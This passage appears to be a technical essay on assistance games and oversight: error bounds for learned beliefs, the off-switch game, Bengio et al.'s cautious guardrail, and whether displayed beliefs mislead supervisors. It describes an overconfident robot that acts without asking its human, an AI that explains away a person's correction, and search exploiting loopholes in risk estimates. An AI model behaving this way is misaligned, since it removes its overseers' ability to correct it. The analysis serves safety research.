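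For a single placement in MBAG, only the probabilities at that location matter, so it is enough to measure $\delta$ there. Measured over whole houses, $\delta$ can be large even when the probabilities at every location are correct. In the earlier example of a four-block wall that is all stone or all wood, the distance between the per-location belief and the exact posterior is 0.875, but this does no harm when the assistant places one block.

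Good calibration doesn't guarantee a small $\delta$. Suppose the exact posterior for stone is 90% in half of all games and 10% in the other half, and the agent always states 50%. Its belief is perfectly calibrated, but $\delta$ is 0.4 every time. To measure $\delta$, researchers need a version of the game small enough that they can compute the exact posterior. Even then, $\delta$ includes only the error from learning. With a real person, the designer also has to add the distance between the posterior under the assumed human model and the posterior under an accurate one.

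The bound fails if the policy ignores the belief, because the middle inequality holds only when $\hat a$ is the best action under $\hat b$. If the expected reward of the agent's action under $\hat b$ is $\kappa$ below that of the best action, the bound becomes $2W\delta + \kappa$. An agent that places wood when its belief gives stone a 95% probability has $\kappa = 0.9 - (-0.9) = 1.8$. A perfectly accurate belief wouldn't prevent that loss. In AssistanceZero without search, only the range of the rewards limits $\kappa$.

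### Why errors can accumulate

A loss of 0.2 per step adds up to 300 points over a 1,500-step game, more than the roughly 200 placements and removals that the simulated builder makes alone. This sum leaves out the effect of early mistakes on later steps. A misplaced block changes what the person does next and can lead to histories that were rare in training. The assistant's belief about the goal is likely to be worse in those cases.

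The same happens when she doesn't behave like the simulated builder. If each of her moves has an independent 5% chance of departing from its behaviour, she is more likely than not to have departed from it at least once after 14 moves.

A bound for long tasks has to allow for both effects. Suppose the stated belief is within $\delta$ of the exact posterior after every possible history, and the agent plans perfectly, using that belief and a correct human model to predict the person's actions. Applying the one-step argument repeatedly gives a maximum loss of

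$$\frac{2W\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ adds up the losses over time. The other arises because a wrong prediction of the person's next action can affect all later rewards. With $W = 2$, $\delta = 0.05$ and AssistanceZero's discount factor of 0.95, the bound is 80. The best and worst possible games differ by only $W/(1-\gamma) = 40$, so this bound rules nothing out. It becomes informative only when $\delta$ is below $(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 0.025 here.

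This bound is much too pessimistic for MBAG, where misplacing a block loses one point and removing the block restores it. It is a more serious concern for tasks with irreversible steps, such as deleting files or sending a message.

### An overconfident robot and its off switch

In the off-switch game, the robot's plan was worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, so a robot with the correct belief waited for permission. Now suppose a learned belief puts the probability of the good outcome at 0.95, and asking reduces the payoff by 0.15.

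| | What the robot expects | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−2) = 0.85 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.20 |
| Ask first | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 − 0.15 = 0.80 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.15 = 0.45 |

The robot acts without asking the human, which leaves her 0.65 worse off on average than if it had asked. It does this even though it has planned correctly and shares her goal. The result in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* covers robots with any belief, so it can predict this choice, but it does not protect her from a robot whose belief is wrong.

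A robot that is 95% sure would still wait if asking carried no penalty and the human never made mistakes, because it would expect 0.95 from waiting and 0.85 from acting. Overconfidence becomes dangerous when asking carries a penalty or the human makes mistakes. Even without a penalty, the robot stops waiting for anyone who errs more than about 9.5% of the time. With a person who errs 10% of the time, the true expected value is 0.46 for waiting and −0.20 for acting.

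The choice is also sensitive to small errors in the robot's belief. Acting looks better than asking only when the stated probability is above 92.5%, so a robot that allowed for an error of 3 percentage points would ask. This suggests that a robot should act without permission only if acting still looks best under every belief within the expected error. The designer would have to estimate that error from cases where the human's goal is known, because a consistently overconfident robot has no internal sign of its error.

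More extreme overconfidence can make the robot explain away a correction. A comment on the forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes an AI convinced that a woman loves vanilla ice cream. If she begs for chocolate instead, the AI may decide that she is biased against admitting her plain tastes.

### Formal bounds for approximate Bayesian agents

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the rule about checking pessimistic beliefs. It considers a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, though we don't know which. If an action is safe enough under even the most pessimistic theory, it is also safe enough under the correct one. The paper excludes theories that the evidence has made too improbable, so that far-fetched ones don't rule out every action.

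Their method for data that arrive in sequence ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The estimated risk of an action is the highest probability of harm under any remaining theory. If $\alpha$ is less than $\varepsilon$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ the estimate never falls below the true risk, however long the agent runs.

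Suppose an assistant started with three equally likely blueprints and now gives them probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The method keeps the first two and drops the third, because 2% is less than 5% of the total. If knocking down a wall would be harmful only under the second blueprint, the average risk is 8% but the cautious estimate is 100%, so the assistant leaves the wall alone. The guarantee holds with probability of about 85%, since $1 - \left(0.05 \div \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 0.85$.

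Bengio and colleagues tested this guardrail in a simulated game with ten actions, where any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent had to infer which of 1,024 possible reward vectors was correct. A 95% guarantee would require $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. With moderate values of $\alpha$, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged the risk over the posterior.

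The method limits the risk of each action but not the total risk over a game. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted any action with a risk of up to 10%. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be about 93%.

This approach could in principle work with beliefs about goals. Each theory could combine a goal with a human model, and harm could mean destroying something the person wanted. But the proof requires an exact posterior and a nonzero prior for the true theory, so it wouldn't protect someone who wants a copper roof if no theory includes one. With $10^{400}$ possible houses, the prior probability of the right one may be so small that the guardrail would have to consider an enormous number of alternatives. AssistanceZero's per-location belief doesn't list complete houses for the guardrail to check. A short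 list of weighted goals, like MindZero's, would suit the guardrail better, although the guarantee would cover only the goals on the list.

Bengio and colleagues leave the effect of approximation error as an open problem. They also warn that an agent might learn to find loopholes in a learned risk estimate. In the same way, an assistant's search could exploit errors in its belief about the human's goal.

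*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* accounts for learning and planning errors. Its agent has five separate learned objectives, ranked from deference to the human first to the task last. In a single step, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible grows in proportion to these errors. The agent asks for permission because asking is its top priority, not because it is uncertain about the goal, so overconfidence would not by itself make it bypass the human. However, an assistant that needed permission for every block would save the person little work.

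The paper's multi-step theorem is much weaker than it first appears. Its assumptions require each safety margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the weights on the first four objectives plus the largest possible weighted task reward. The smallest margin can't exceed the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of $B_{\max}$. The condition can therefore hold only if

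$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} < \frac{1}{4}, \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma < \frac{1}{9}$$

An agent with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1/9 barely looks beyond its next action, whereas AssistanceZero uses 0.95. The bound also multiplies the errors by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With $\gamma$ below 1/9, this multiplier is over 7,000 after five rounds.

The theorem also assumes a maximum error for every possible history, although the abstract refers to mean-squared error. A network can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in rare situations. The theorem is about errors in the five objectives, so applying it to a goal belief would require a further proof that a small error in the belief causes only a small error in each objective.

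### Partial assurance or false assurance

Supporters of readable beliefs can argue that partial assurance is better than none. If an assistant displays a 90% probability that the roof should be wood, the person can correct any mistake before the assistant places a block. Researchers can also test the stated belief directly, whereas with an end-to-end policy they first have to find where and how the network represents the goal.

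The opposing argument is that an unverified belief can be worse than no belief, because people will trust it. AssistanceZero without search would still display the same sensible percentages, but its policy head would choose every action. The overconfident robot does act on its belief, but the belief is wrong. In both cases, a supervisor who sees 95% on the screen may stop paying attention when she should step in.

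Whether displaying the assistant's belief improves oversight depends partly on whether the supervisor reads it in addition to watching the assistant's actions or instead of watching them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant would make 100 harmful mistakes. In 60 of them the stated belief is visibly wrong, and in the other 40 it looks fine but the policy did not use it. A supervisor who watches only the actions would catch 70. She might catch more if she also reads the belief, but at most 60 if she reads only the belief.

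For AssistanceZero, the case for false assurance is currently stronger than the case for partial assurance, because no published test shows that its stated belief is accurate or controls its actions. That belief is useful for finding faults, but it isn't yet a reason to supervise the assistant less. The case for partial assurance is better for MindZero because it avoids AssistanceZero's main bypass, but someone still has to check that its stated goals are right.
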